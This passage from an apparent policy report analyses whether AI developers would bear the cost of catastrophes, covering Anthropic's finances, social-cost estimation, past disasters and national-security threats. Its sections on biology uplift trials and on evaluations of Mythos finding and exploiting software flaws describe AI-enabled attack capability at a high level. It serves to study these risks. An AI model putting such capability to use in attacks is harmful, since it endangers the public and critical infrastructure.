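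Anthropic had no share price when it filed its plans, but people were betting on its value in prediction markets. By Mowshowitz's reading of those markets, news of slower growth in the third quarter lowered that value by about 4%. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May. At that valuation, a 4% drop cost the owners nearly $40 billion, more than 25 times the copyright settlement. An executive trying to protect the company's value would have had more reason to worry about growth than about lawsuits of that size.

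### Market value is not money to pay claims

A company valued at $965 billion might not be able to pay victims that much. Its valuation depends on profits that investors hope it will earn, and a catastrophe could destroy those hopes before any court reached a judgment. Mowshowitz, citing Anthropic's filing, writes that the company has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand. The table shows how much of a large award Anthropic could pay from the money on hand, and how much it could pay if someone bought the whole company at its May valuation.

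| Damages awarded | Share payable from $131 billion on hand | Share payable if the company sold for $965 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 100% | 100% |
| $200 billion | 66% | 100% |
| $1,000 billion | 13% | 97% |
| $5,000 billion | 3% | 19% |

Even the middle column may be too generous. Mowshowitz and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, both put Anthropic's spending commitments at roughly $800 billion, which Mowshowitz describes as commitments to buy computing power. If the company failed, suppliers could claim for broken contracts, and in an American bankruptcy they would generally share what was left with the victims. If victims were owed $1,000 billion and suppliers $200 billion, both groups would receive about 11 cents on the dollar from the $131 billion.

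Less is known about OpenAI's position. Its valuation was below Anthropic's when Bloomberg Law compared them in June 2026, and Parekh does not expect it to list its shares until 2027. In 2025, when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at about $60 billion, Trout asked whether each company could pay an unexpected $20 billion. He thought OpenAI probably did not have the cash, and that its survival would depend on whether investors put in more money or rushed to withdraw. Anthropic was in a similar position then, but it could now pay $20 billion from cash on hand.

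Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could certainly have paid for a $20 billion accident. In 2025 each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars and a much higher market value, in the low trillions. Trout's view that other pressures matter more than an inability to pay is convincing for an accident of that size. But a company of any size is judgment-proof if the harm it might do exceeds what it owns. The $5 trillion cyberattack that Ball imagined would exceed the market value of nearly any company.

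A large developer may also own little that victims could sell to recover their losses. A railway's creditors can sell its track and trains, but much of an AI start-up's value lies in its algorithms, its reputation and its staff's knowledge. The staff can leave, and California, where many of them work, does not enforce agreements not to join a rival. A large corporate group can also put a risky activity into a subsidiary with few assets, and a court will not usually make the parent company pay the subsidiary's debts.

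### Fear for the company's survival

An incident can cost a developer's owners more than victims can collect. If an incident destroyed Anthropic, its owners would lose the company's whole value, including the part that victims could never receive. The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric built a model around this point, which Trout discusses at length. In their model, which counts lost future profits, a company with valuable prospects may take more care than the basic judgment-proof model predicts, and sometimes more than is best for society.

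Evans and Gilpatric add, however, that a company can fail either because it has to pay for an accident or because it doesn't make enough money. Spending on safety makes the first kind of failure less likely, but it uses up money and so makes the second more likely. The company therefore takes extra care if accidents are the greater threat to its survival, but even less care than the basic judgment-proof model predicts if poor financial results are the greater threat.

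In a hypothetical example, a start-up is worth $60 billion to its owners as long as it survives. An accident would do $20 billion of harm and ruin the company. A $100 million safety programme would cut the chance of the accident by 0.3 percentage points. This would save society $60 million in expected harm, which is less than the programme costs. But the owners would lose the whole company in an accident, so the programme would save them $180 million in expected losses, and they pay for it.

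Suppose the programme would also delay the next product and raise by 0.4 percentage points the chance that the company falls fatally behind its rivals. The delay would cost the owners $240 million in expected value, so they would reject the programme. They would still reject it if the accident would do $200 billion of harm and the programme would save society an expected $600 million.

The direction of the effect therefore depends on what a developer's managers fear most. Trout thinks most AI start-ups fear falling behind more than they fear a rare catastrophe, since they lose money quickly and must keep growing to keep their investors. Studies in other industries have found less safe products or more workplace injuries at companies with thin profits. This fits the theory, although a company short of money might cut safety spending for many other reasons. Evans and Gilpatric also assume that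 most companies' profits cluster around a middle value. An AI start-up may be more likely to either succeed greatly or fail, in which case the care it takes can rise or fall unevenly as it gets richer.

Anthropic's finances have changed since Trout wrote. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, and with $131 billion on hand it is in little danger of running out soon. On Evans and Gilpatric's reasoning, it should now worry relatively more about accidents. But it evidently still fears falling behind. Mowshowitz reports its claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use its models to build better ones, and EconoTimes reports that it warned investors that extra safety testing could hurt its competitive position.

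Owners also care about more than money. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic says it must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with a stated public purpose. Its founders will also hold 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters, so outside investors could not easily force them to cut safety spending. A company like this may take more care than its private cost would justify, but a regulator cannot reliably tell how much more.

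### The prospect of a rescue

The private cost of an incident falls if the developer expects the government to rescue it. A government would find it hard to promise to let an essential industry collapse, and economists call the resulting loss of caution *charity hazard*. In the earlier catastrophe example, a developer with $100 billion to lose would spend about $350 million on care if victims were certain to sue. If it expected a rescue to spare its owners 40% of the loss, it would spend only about $90 million.

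Trout points out that instead of bailing the developer out, the government might pay for the emergency response, compensate victims, or give the developer cheap loans and favourable contracts afterwards. Whenever the developer does not repay the money, taxpayers bear part of its cost, so the cost gap widens while the social cost stays the same.

The government is likely to rescue a company when a disaster is too large to ignore and the company is too important to lose. AI developers may come to meet both conditions, since American administrations of both parties have treated the industry as vital to the economy and national security. A developer on which the armed forces depend might have the most reason to expect help after a national security disaster, which is one of the harms at the centre of the principle.

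The history of other industries is mixed. Trout found in a brief review that the companies responsible for the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill seem to have received quite limited public charity, although they relied on the government's emergency services. But there is evidence that insurers became less careful than those in comparable countries under a federal programme that shares the cost of terrorist attacks with them.

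A government might also punish the industry instead of rescuing it. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, regulators and the public turned against nuclear power, and Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. A developer that expects such a reaction has more to lose than its legal liability. A regulator should therefore estimate the developer's cost both with a rescue and with a forced closure, because a developer would take less care if it expected a rescue and more if it expected a closure.

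### Putting the items together

Suppose an attacker uses a model to shut down a power grid, causing $200 billion of damage, and the developer has Anthropic's revenue, cash and valuation. The table gives low and high estimates of the private cost, using invented probabilities. The estimates for fines use the 7% ceiling. The high estimate for lost customers assumes the developer loses 10% of its revenue for three years and half of the lost revenue would have been profit.

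| Item | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | 2% chance of paying $50 billion: $1 billion | 30% chance of paying $200 billion: $60 billion |
| Fines | None | $4.7 billion |
| Paid by insurers | None, because the policy excludes infrastructure | None |
| Lost customers | 1% of revenue for one year: $0.3 billion | $10 billion |
| Total if the company survives | $1.3 billion | $75 billion |
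| Chance that the company fails and its owners lose $965 billion | None | 10% |
| Expected private cost | $1.3 billion | $164 billion |

The high estimate is more than a hundred times the low one, and the cost gap could be from $36 billion to $199 billion. Most of the difference comes from the chance of a large award and the chance that the company fails, which are also the hardest to estimate. If the chance of failure were 15%, the private cost would exceed the $200 billion of damage, and on these figures the owners would have ample reason to prevent the attack. A regulator should be cautious about claiming a precise gap for an incident of this size.

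The uncertainty matters much less for a still larger incident. If the attack did $5 trillion of damage, the owners could lose at most the $965 billion their shares are worth, so the cost gap would be over $4 trillion whatever figures the regulator put in the table.

### What companies tell investors

Companies' reports to investors are another way to see which harms they expect to pay for. A company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so it has to report harm to outsiders only if that harm could also cost it money. Allmendinger and colleagues tested how often companies report such harm. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, recorded between January 2016 and September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved.

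Two language models sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into 24 types, and samples were checked against a human coder's judgment. Filings from before and after the event were available for 1,901 incidents. In half of these, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next regular report. In 44.5% it disclosed the risk both times, and in only 5.2% did it add the risk afterwards.

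Companies had disclosed the relevant risk in advance in 67% of system failures, which include errors, unreliable systems and security flaws, but in only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, such as disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable news, and the concentration of power. To test whether chance could explain this gap, the researchers shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents. Based on the shuffled data, they expected advance disclosure in 29% of social system harms, but they found it in 1%.

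Disclosure has become more common since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The share of incidents with an undisclosed risk type fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For social system harms, however, the share since the start of 2024 was still 96%.

We would expect this pattern if companies bear the losses from system failures and outsiders bear social harms. Fraud also fits the pattern. In 42% of incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation, the company had not disclosed the risk, and in most of these incidents someone else had misused the system, so the losses fell on the people they cheated. But Allmendinger and colleagues had data only on what companies disclosed, not on what the incidents cost them. A company may not disclose a real cost, and a very large company may omit an incident because its cost is small relative to revenue. Amazon and Apple rarely disclosed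 the relevant risk even when their systems injured workers or failed users. The sample also excludes private companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

Disclosure is even weaker evidence of how careful a company is, because lawyers can add a general warning about AI to a filing without anyone changing the product, and engineers can fix a danger that the filing never mentions. When an incident occurred after a company had disclosed the risk, the company left the passage unchanged or made only vague edits in 88% of cases. Some companies did act after an incident. The driverless-car company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in 2023, and Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved its privacy settlement. The researchers attribute such changes to pressure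 from regulators, courts and the press. Disclosure may still help in some industries. In a study they cite, injuries at American mines fell after operators had to report their safety records to investors.

Anthropic's IPO filing shows why a regulator should not assume that a developer would bear the cost of every risk it lists. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. Yet the company tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Nobody could sue the company after human extinction, so the warning does not show how much of such a loss Anthropic would bear.

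## Estimating what an incident would cost the public

To complete the comparison, a regulator needs to estimate the incident's social cost. It first specifies what happens in the incident and lists everyone who would be harmed. It then puts a monetary value on the direct losses, the deaths and injuries, and the wider disruption, and multiplies the total by the probability of the incident.

A regulator should describe the incident in enough detail for engineers, insurers and hospital managers to estimate its costs. It could specify that "an attacker uses an AI model to cut off power to 30 million people in one region for a week in January", rather than just "an attack on the power grid". The regulator should also decide whose losses to count. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites the cybersecurity firm ESET's finding that NotPetya, malware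 that spread around the world in 2017, did 80% of its damage in Ukraine. A regulator outside Ukraine that counted only domestic losses would have left out most of the harm.

The losers include the people and businesses left without electricity, their customers and suppliers elsewhere, the taxpayers who fund the emergency response, and the developer itself.

Money that only changes hands does not belong in the total cost of an incident. If a court makes the developer pay a victim $1 million, the loss moves from the victim to the developer but gets no larger. An insurance payment also moves the loss, and a fine moves money from the developer to the government. If a stranded passenger buys a ticket from another airline, the first airline's lost fare overstates what society has lost, because the other airline gains a fare.

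A fine can therefore push the developer's private cost above the social cost. If an incident did $1 billion of harm, and the developer paid $1 billion in damages and a $4.7 billion fine, the developer's private cost would be $5.7 billion.

### Putting a price on deaths

Economists price deaths with the *value of a statistical life*, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a blackout, so we would expect one of them to die. If each would pay $1,420 to remove the risk, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death.

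The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) points out that people already weigh their safety against other things when they choose jobs and products, and that economists can infer a price from these choices. The figure is not what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

A blackout that killed 2,000 people would cost $28.4 billion in lives alone. The earlier comparison of four harms put the social cost of an engineered pandemic at $5 trillion. At the same value per death, that covers only about 350,000 deaths and no lost output. A pandemic that killed a million people would cost $14.2 trillion in lives alone.

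Large totals are less reliable than small ones, because the value per death is estimated from small risks spread over many people. A million deaths at once might do harm that no individual considered when choosing a job, but people's incomes limit what they could pay to avoid a large risk. The official value, which was $9.1 million per death in 2012, rises with prices and incomes, so a regulator comparing several harms should value all of them in the same year's money.

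### What three past disasters cost

On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Five days later, Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, would have $5.4 billion in direct losses. Parametrix, which insures companies against such outages, expected airlines to lose an average of $143 million each and manufacturers $6 million. Health care lost the most of any sector, $1.94 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*.

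CrowdStrike recorded outage costs, after insurance, of $60.1 million in the year to January 2025 and $117.7 million the following year. CrowdStrike's *Current Report* (2026) adds $3.6 million for the six months to July 2026. That brings the total to about $181 million, so these large companies lost about $30 for every dollar the outage cost CrowdStrike.

This ratio is rough. The true ratio could be higher, because Parametrix's estimate leaves out smaller companies, companies abroad and stranded passengers. It could also be lower, because some of the airlines' lost fares went to rivals, and the $181 million leaves out CrowdStrike's lost sales and the special packages it offered to keep its customers. If the lost sales and packages cost CrowdStrike another $300 million, the ratio would be about 11 to 1.

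By July 2026 CrowdStrike had $5 billion in cash, nearly as much as Parametrix's whole estimate, so a lack of money does not explain why it escaped the cost. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its annual report, describes the state of the lawsuits in March 2026. A court had dismissed a claim by airline passengers, who appealed, and a claim by investors had failed for good. Delta Air Lines was still pursuing a suit that alleged gross negligence, and a large award to Delta would narrow the gap between CrowdStrike's own costs and the losses to others.

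Customers did not punish CrowdStrike much either, since its chief executive called the quarter to July 2026 the best in its history. In Shavell's model, CrowdStrike would be a firm with enough assets to pay for the harm but a low chance of being sued successfully. Most of those who lost money in Parametrix's estimate were probably CrowdStrike's customers, so a company can leave even people who have a contract with it to bear a large cost.

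NotPetya did more damage. It spread from the servers of a small Ukrainian software firm, and the White House blamed the Russian military. CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, from a cyber defence centre linked to NATO, puts worldwide losses at more than $10 billion. The attackers had collected only about $10,000 in ransom by early July 2017, so they did roughly $1 million of damage for each dollar they took. CCDCOE knows of no further steps the victims took against Russia after governments publicly blamed it.

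The amount the software firm paid does not seem to be public. Even if it had paid $10 million, the ratio would have been 1,000 to 1. Of the three disasters, NotPetya most resembles the misuse of an AI model, because an attacker beyond the reach of courts exploited a company's product and the company could present itself as another victim.

Counting only the firms that malware hits directly also understates the loss. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) found that NotPetya's effects spread from those firms to their customers and amplified the initial fall in profits fourfold. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more.

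The oil company BP put its own cost from the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill at $61.6 billion, Fortune (2017) reported. Economists have not settled the total damage, but it would have to be about $1.8 trillion for the ratio of damage to company cost to match CrowdStrike's. If the damage was $120 billion, the ratio was about 2 to 1. It could have been below 1 to 1, because BP's cost includes fines. The gap between the damage and BP's cost may have been fairly small, even for such a large disaster, because BP was rich and it was clear whose well was leaking.

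### From a list of losses to a range

The table shows the estimated cost of the week-long blackout. All its figures are invented except the value of a statistical life. The high estimate for losses elsewhere is three times the region's own lost output. This makes the combined loss four times the initial one, the same ratio that Crosignani and colleagues found for profits. The household estimates assume that each person would pay $20, $100 or $200 a day to have power.

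| Loss | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs and spoiled goods | $5 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Output that businesses in the region never make up | $20 billion | $45 billion | $70 billion |
| Losses of customers and suppliers elsewhere | $10 billion | $90 billion | $210 billion |
| Deaths (500, 2,000 or 5,000) | $7 billion | $28 billion | $71 billion |
| Disruption to households | $4 billion | $21 billion | $42 billion |
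| Total | $46 billion | $194 billion | $413 billion |

The middle total is close to the $200 billion assumed for a grid attack in the earlier examples. The high total is nine times the low one, mostly because it is hard to tell how far the disruption would spread.

The probability is even harder to estimate. If experts' estimates range from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 30, the expected cost ranges from $46 million a year (low total, low probability) to almost $14 billion (high total, high probability). The middle total with a probability of 1 in 100 gives $1.9 billion a year. Publishing only that figure would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

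A regulator can also calculate how likely an attack would have to be for a programme to pay for itself. The grid programme in the earlier comparison cost $400 million a year and cut the chance of an attack by 40%, so it breaks even when the expected cost of attacks is $1 billion a year. That is equivalent to an attack about once every 46 years using the low total, 194 years using the middle total, and 413 years using the high total. Experts who can't agree on a probability may still agree that it is above or below one of these thresholds.

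### Incidents with no record

An incident that has never happened has no historical frequency. The historical record can also mislead, because people tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst possible. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining war-gamers' scenarios with estimates from insurance underwriters, who price risks for insurers.

In one procedure, an agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely the event is over a given period and how much damage it would do. The underwriters also revise their estimates for events that have really happened. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the story, and then writes the next one.

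The US Treasury already does something similar for terrorism. In a 2024 exercise, it asked insurers to imagine that a car bomb with 100 pounds of explosive went off at a named street corner in Atlanta and sent a cloud of radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres to the north-east. The insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. In a version for AI, Carpenter and colleagues imagine that a terrorist makes a nerve agent with a model's help and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars carrying 5,000 people that morning. If 500 of them died, the deaths alone would cost $7.1 billion.

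Each scenario has an expected yearly loss of λξ, where λ is the number of such events expected in a year and ξ is the average loss from one. The agency adds up these losses across its scenarios, making sure that no two describe the same event. An analyst who never works through scenarios has a probability π of thinking of a given danger anyway, and so leaves out (1 − π)λξ on average. An attack expected once in 200 years that would do $20 billion of damage has an expected loss of $100 million a year. An analyst with a 30% chance of thinking of it would leave out $70 million of that on average.

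This does not prove that the method is accurate. Carpenter and colleagues measure the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, not against the truth, and they assume that the underwriters' mistakes average out to zero. No real event is available to correct those mistakes. The Treasury's exercise is a precedent only for estimating losses, because the Treasury does not ask insurers how likely the bomb is. The exercise also covers only insured losses, so a regulator would have to add uninsured damage and put its own price on deaths.

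Loss estimates can vary widely even for a specific scenario. In 2017 the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the modelling firm Cyence estimated that a major attack on cloud services would cost about $53 billion on average but could cost $121 billion (Fortune, 2017). The lowest average loss among the cyberattacks they considered was $4.6 billion (Fortune, 2017).

The method might also make a regulator too fearful, because a vivid story can seem more likely than it is. Carpenter and colleagues separate the writers from the underwriters so that the underwriters can give a frightening story a probability close to zero. If the story frightens the underwriters too, one inflated estimate could push the total past the threshold for delaying or banning a product. An early round is more likely to have this problem because there are few other estimates to dilute the inflated one.

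The model treats catastrophes as independent, but attacks often come in clusters after someone discovers a new flaw, and a grid failure can spread to financial markets. Clustering doesn't necessarily change the average yearly loss, but it makes the worst years much worse. Attackers could also learn from published stories, so an agency would have to keep some of them secret.

The stories can be useful even if the probability estimates are unreliable. In the subway story, the attack depends on a request to an AI model and on access to a laboratory, and the authorities could monitor both. A regulator could compare the cost of monitoring with the loss in the story before anyone agreed on how likely the attack was.

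### Counting only what AI adds

Criminals and hostile governments attacked power grids before they had capable AI, so AI is responsible only for the increase in expected harm:

p₁h₁ − p₀h₀

Here p₁ and h₁ are the probability and the harm with the AI system, and p₀ and h₀ are what they would be without it. Suppose AI raises the chance of the $194 billion blackout from 1 in 200 a year to 1 in 100. The expected cost with AI is $1.94 billion a year, of which AI adds $970 million. The regulator should likewise count only the increase in the developer's private cost, or it will compare the extra harm to the public with the developer's whole expected loss.

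One way to measure the increase is to give the same task to people with and without a model. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND, in which teams playing terrorists planned biological attacks about as well with a model as without one. Models have improved greatly since then, so the results of such comparisons soon go out of date.

The choice of baseline also depends on which developers a rule would cover. Suppose two developers sell equally capable models, and an attacker could use either. If one developer withdrew its model, the attacker would switch to the other, so each developer could truthfully argue that its own model adds almost no harm. But together the two models add $970 million in harm a year. A regulator considering a rule for both should count the full $970 million, while a rule that binds only one might prevent very little.

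### Benefits that developers do not capture

A model such as Anthropic's Mythos also protects outsiders when software companies use it to fix flaws. Suppose these fixes save outsiders $600 million a year, while the model adds $970 million a year to their expected losses from attacks. Withdrawing the model would then save outsiders a net $370 million a year, but the developer and its paying customers would lose whatever they gained from it.

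The amount to deduct depends on what the rule would do. A safeguard that blocked half of the attacks and none of the repairs would save $485 million a year, with no lost repairs to deduct. The regulator should deduct the full $600 million only when deciding whether the model should be available at all.

If a hospital spends more on security only because AI has made attacks easier, that spending is part of the social cost, even if no attack succeeds. A regulator should therefore not count security companies' extra sales as a public benefit. CrowdStrike's chief executive credits Mythos with bringing "mass-market acceptance that AI adoption needs security", and the company's revenue rose by 26% in the year to the second quarter.

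### How outside losses change the best level of use

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a business that uses AI and works out how far losses to outsiders should limit that use. The business chooses how widely to deploy AI, α, and how much to spend on security, d. Its profit is:

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] · λαθ − d

In the model, θ is the AI's capability, and μ reflects how well the business has adapted its work to use it. The growing cost of reorganising work around AI is α²/2. The chance of a security breach through the AI system is α/(α + d), and the damage if one happens is λαθ, where λ here measures how costly breaches are. Choi counts only the risk that AI adds. Breaches do more damage when the AI is more capable because businesses tend to give more capable AI access to more of their data and systems.

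If security spending is worthwhile, the best level of deployment for the business is:

θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

Now suppose outsiders lose e dollars for every dollar the business loses in a breach. If a regulator can limit deployment but the business still chooses its own security spending, the best level for society is:

θ + μ + 1 − (2 + e)√(λθ)

Choi sets θ and μ at 2, bases λ on IBM's 2024 figures for the cost of data breaches, and picks illustrative values of e. The table's last column uses Choi's formula for a regulator that could also set security spending. The levels are an index, not a share of the business's work.

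| Industry | Outsiders' loss per dollar the business loses (e) | Best for the business | Best for society, if the regulator limits only deployment | Best for society, if it also sets security spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | $0.30 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Industrial | $0.50 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Finance | $1.00 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Health care | $1.50 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

In retail the business deploys slightly too much AI. In finance, where outsiders lose as much as the business does, it deploys about seven times as much as would be best if the regulator could limit only deployment. The zero for health care depends on an assumed value of e, so it is not a case for banning AI in hospitals. In real industries, too, the right limit can change a great deal with the outside loss, which is usually the number a regulator knows least about.

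Better AI can widen the gap between how much AI a business deploys and how much would be best for society. If θ rises from 2 to 2.5 in finance, the business increases its deployment from about 1.8 to 2.0, but the best level for society falls from about 0.26 to 0.20. For the business, the extra capability outweighs the extra risk that the business itself bears, but it doesn't outweigh the risk to everyone.

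Choi suggests that policy should aim to make breaches less damaging, and treats limits on deployment as second-best. A bank, for example, could give an AI system only the data it needs for each task. If this cut λ in finance from 1.25 to 0.8, the best level of deployment for society would rise from 0.3 to 1.2. Choi's model describes businesses that use AI, but a developer deciding how widely to release an AI system also ignores some losses to outsiders. Safeguards that limit the damage could make a wider release acceptable.

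Choi's calculation includes losses to outsiders but no gains. If each unit of deployment also gave outsiders a benefit, the best level of deployment for society would rise by the size of that benefit. In finance, a benefit of about 1.6 per unit would offset the losses to outsiders and make the business's own choice the best one for society. That is about 40% of what the first unit of deployment earns the business before security costs.

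## National security threats put to the test

AI developers and governments usually focus on four dangers when they discuss national security: a biological or chemical attack, a cyberattack on infrastructure, a hostile state stealing a model's weights, and the loss of control of an AI system. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A regulator can ask the same four questions about each danger: whether the developer could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, who knows more about the risk, and how much courts or rules would cost to run.

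The cost gap for these dangers tends to be large. Most of the victims would be strangers to the developer, and if they sued, the developer could argue that the attacker's crime caused the harm. A court may agree and decide that the developer owes nothing, and the attacker may be in hiding, abroad or penniless. The victims would also have to prove which model the attacker used, which is hard if the attacker ran a copied model on a private machine or got a little help from each of several models.

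Insurance rarely makes up the difference, because policies usually exclude war-like acts. The same malware might be covered if a criminal gang released it but not if an army did. The exclusion leaves less money for victims and gives insurers no reason to inspect a developer's precautions or charge more for poor ones. It doesn't in itself make a developer careless, since a developer without cover bears its own losses.

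Secrecy adds to the problem. An intelligence agency might learn that a hostile group had used a particular model but refuse to tell a court how it knew, and the victims would then lose a case they should have won. Secrecy may also keep the developer from learning of the danger.

The expected gap also depends on how likely an incident is, and the evidence about that differs greatly from one danger to the next.

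### Biological or chemical attack

No AI developer could pay for a severe pandemic. A million deaths would cost $14.2 trillion, nearly 15 times Anthropic's valuation in May 2026. The deaths in the imagined nerve-agent attack on the New York subway would cost $7.1 billion, which Anthropic could pay from cash on hand, so how much of that cost the public would bear depends on whether the victims could win in court. They would have a better chance than the victims of a pandemic, because police might find the attacker's computer within days, while a disease could spread for weeks before anyone suspected that a person had made it.

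The developer and the government each have information the other needs. The developer can see what people ask its model, while government scientists know which agents are most dangerous and intelligence agencies may know who wants them. Testing a few frontier models would cost little compared with a loss of trillions, but filters that block dangerous answers can also block answers biologists need for useful work.

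The largest public trial of whether AI helps novices in a laboratory found no clear effect (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use the internet and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

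The main measure was the share of participants who completed the three core tasks. The table compares the result with what people had expected.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other measures slightly favoured the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After pooling data from all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to the models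 multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35.

That range is too wide to base a budget on. Suppose that without AI, novices had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $5 trillion pandemic, an expected cost of $500 million a year. If models multiplied that chance by 1.32, they would add $160 million a year to that cost. At the top of the range they would add $675 million, and at the bottom they would save $155 million, perhaps by giving novices bad advice.

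The trial may overstate what novices could do, because the researchers supplied the materials and a working laboratory, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. Today's models may also help more than the trial measured, since they are much better than those of mid-2025. The trial does not show how much a model would help a trained biologist.

More recent evidence comes from developers. In a reply to critics reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company has seen worrying results in trials of how much its models help with dangerous biology, and that it has blocked possible attempts to use them for bioweapons. His account is a reason for concern, but he is an interested party. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month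 gap in one of its chemical and biological filters, which the company had failed to notice. The case for acting on this threat still rests more on the size of the possible harm than on proof that AI has made an attack likely.

### Cyberattack on infrastructure

Anthropic could pay most of a $200 billion award for a blackout, but the victims would struggle to win one. The attacker committed the crime, the software's maker left the flaw in, and the grid operator may have failed to repair it, so a court could divide the blame or find Anthropic not liable.

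Knowledge is just as scattered here, since the developer knows what its model can do, the operator knows where its network is weak, and an intelligence agency may know who is probing that network. A regulator could combine what they know, though it would need skilled staff with security clearances. Testing is easier than in biology, because a computer can check whether an attack on a simulated network has worked. A rule that holds back a model imposes a greater burden than testing does, because defenders lose a tool for fixing weaknesses.

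Public evidence about what AI can do is much stronger in cybersecurity than in biology. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes how Mythos, without human help, found and exploited flaws unknown to the software's makers in every major operating system and web browser. Finding a flaw and writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it, are separate skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on each.

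To measure how well AI models write exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into an index. On this index, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The gain in finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws on record among 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, after Mythos Preview appeared. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, so they were searching much harder than before, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program, had already used several other AI tools when they tried the model, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI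 thinks the model's main advantage in this work may be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious, which saves human reviewers time.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a state-run testing body without regulatory powers, tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated cyberattacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. On one simulated network, according to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. However, AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, the journalist Tom Quinn reported.

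There is strong evidence that AI can do much of the technical work of an attack, and weaker evidence that somebody will use it to shut down a grid. We can learn little about rare events from a few quiet months, so the lack of a catastrophe after the launch of GPT-5.5, which sceptics point to, is weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if AI had raised the chance of a major attack to 1 in 10 a year, three months would pass without one about 97% of the time.

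### Theft of model weights

A developer is also a victim when a hostile state steals its model weights, so it has some reason to guard them. How much it loses depends on how the state uses the weights. If the state gives them to a company that sells the model cheaply around the world, the developer loses customers. If the state's army or spies use the model quietly, the developer keeps its own copy and all its customers, so it may lose almost nothing. Anthropic, which does not sell to companies based in China, would have few Chinese sales to lose in either case. A developer guided by its own losses would therefore protect its weights against commercial rivals but spend too little on protecting them against armies and spies.

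Lawsuits would do little to correct this. The victims of a later attack would have to prove that the state stole the weights and used them in the attack, and that the developer was careless about security. The state would not help them, and the developer might not know about the theft. If the attack were large enough, the developer couldn't pay the damages even if the victims won.

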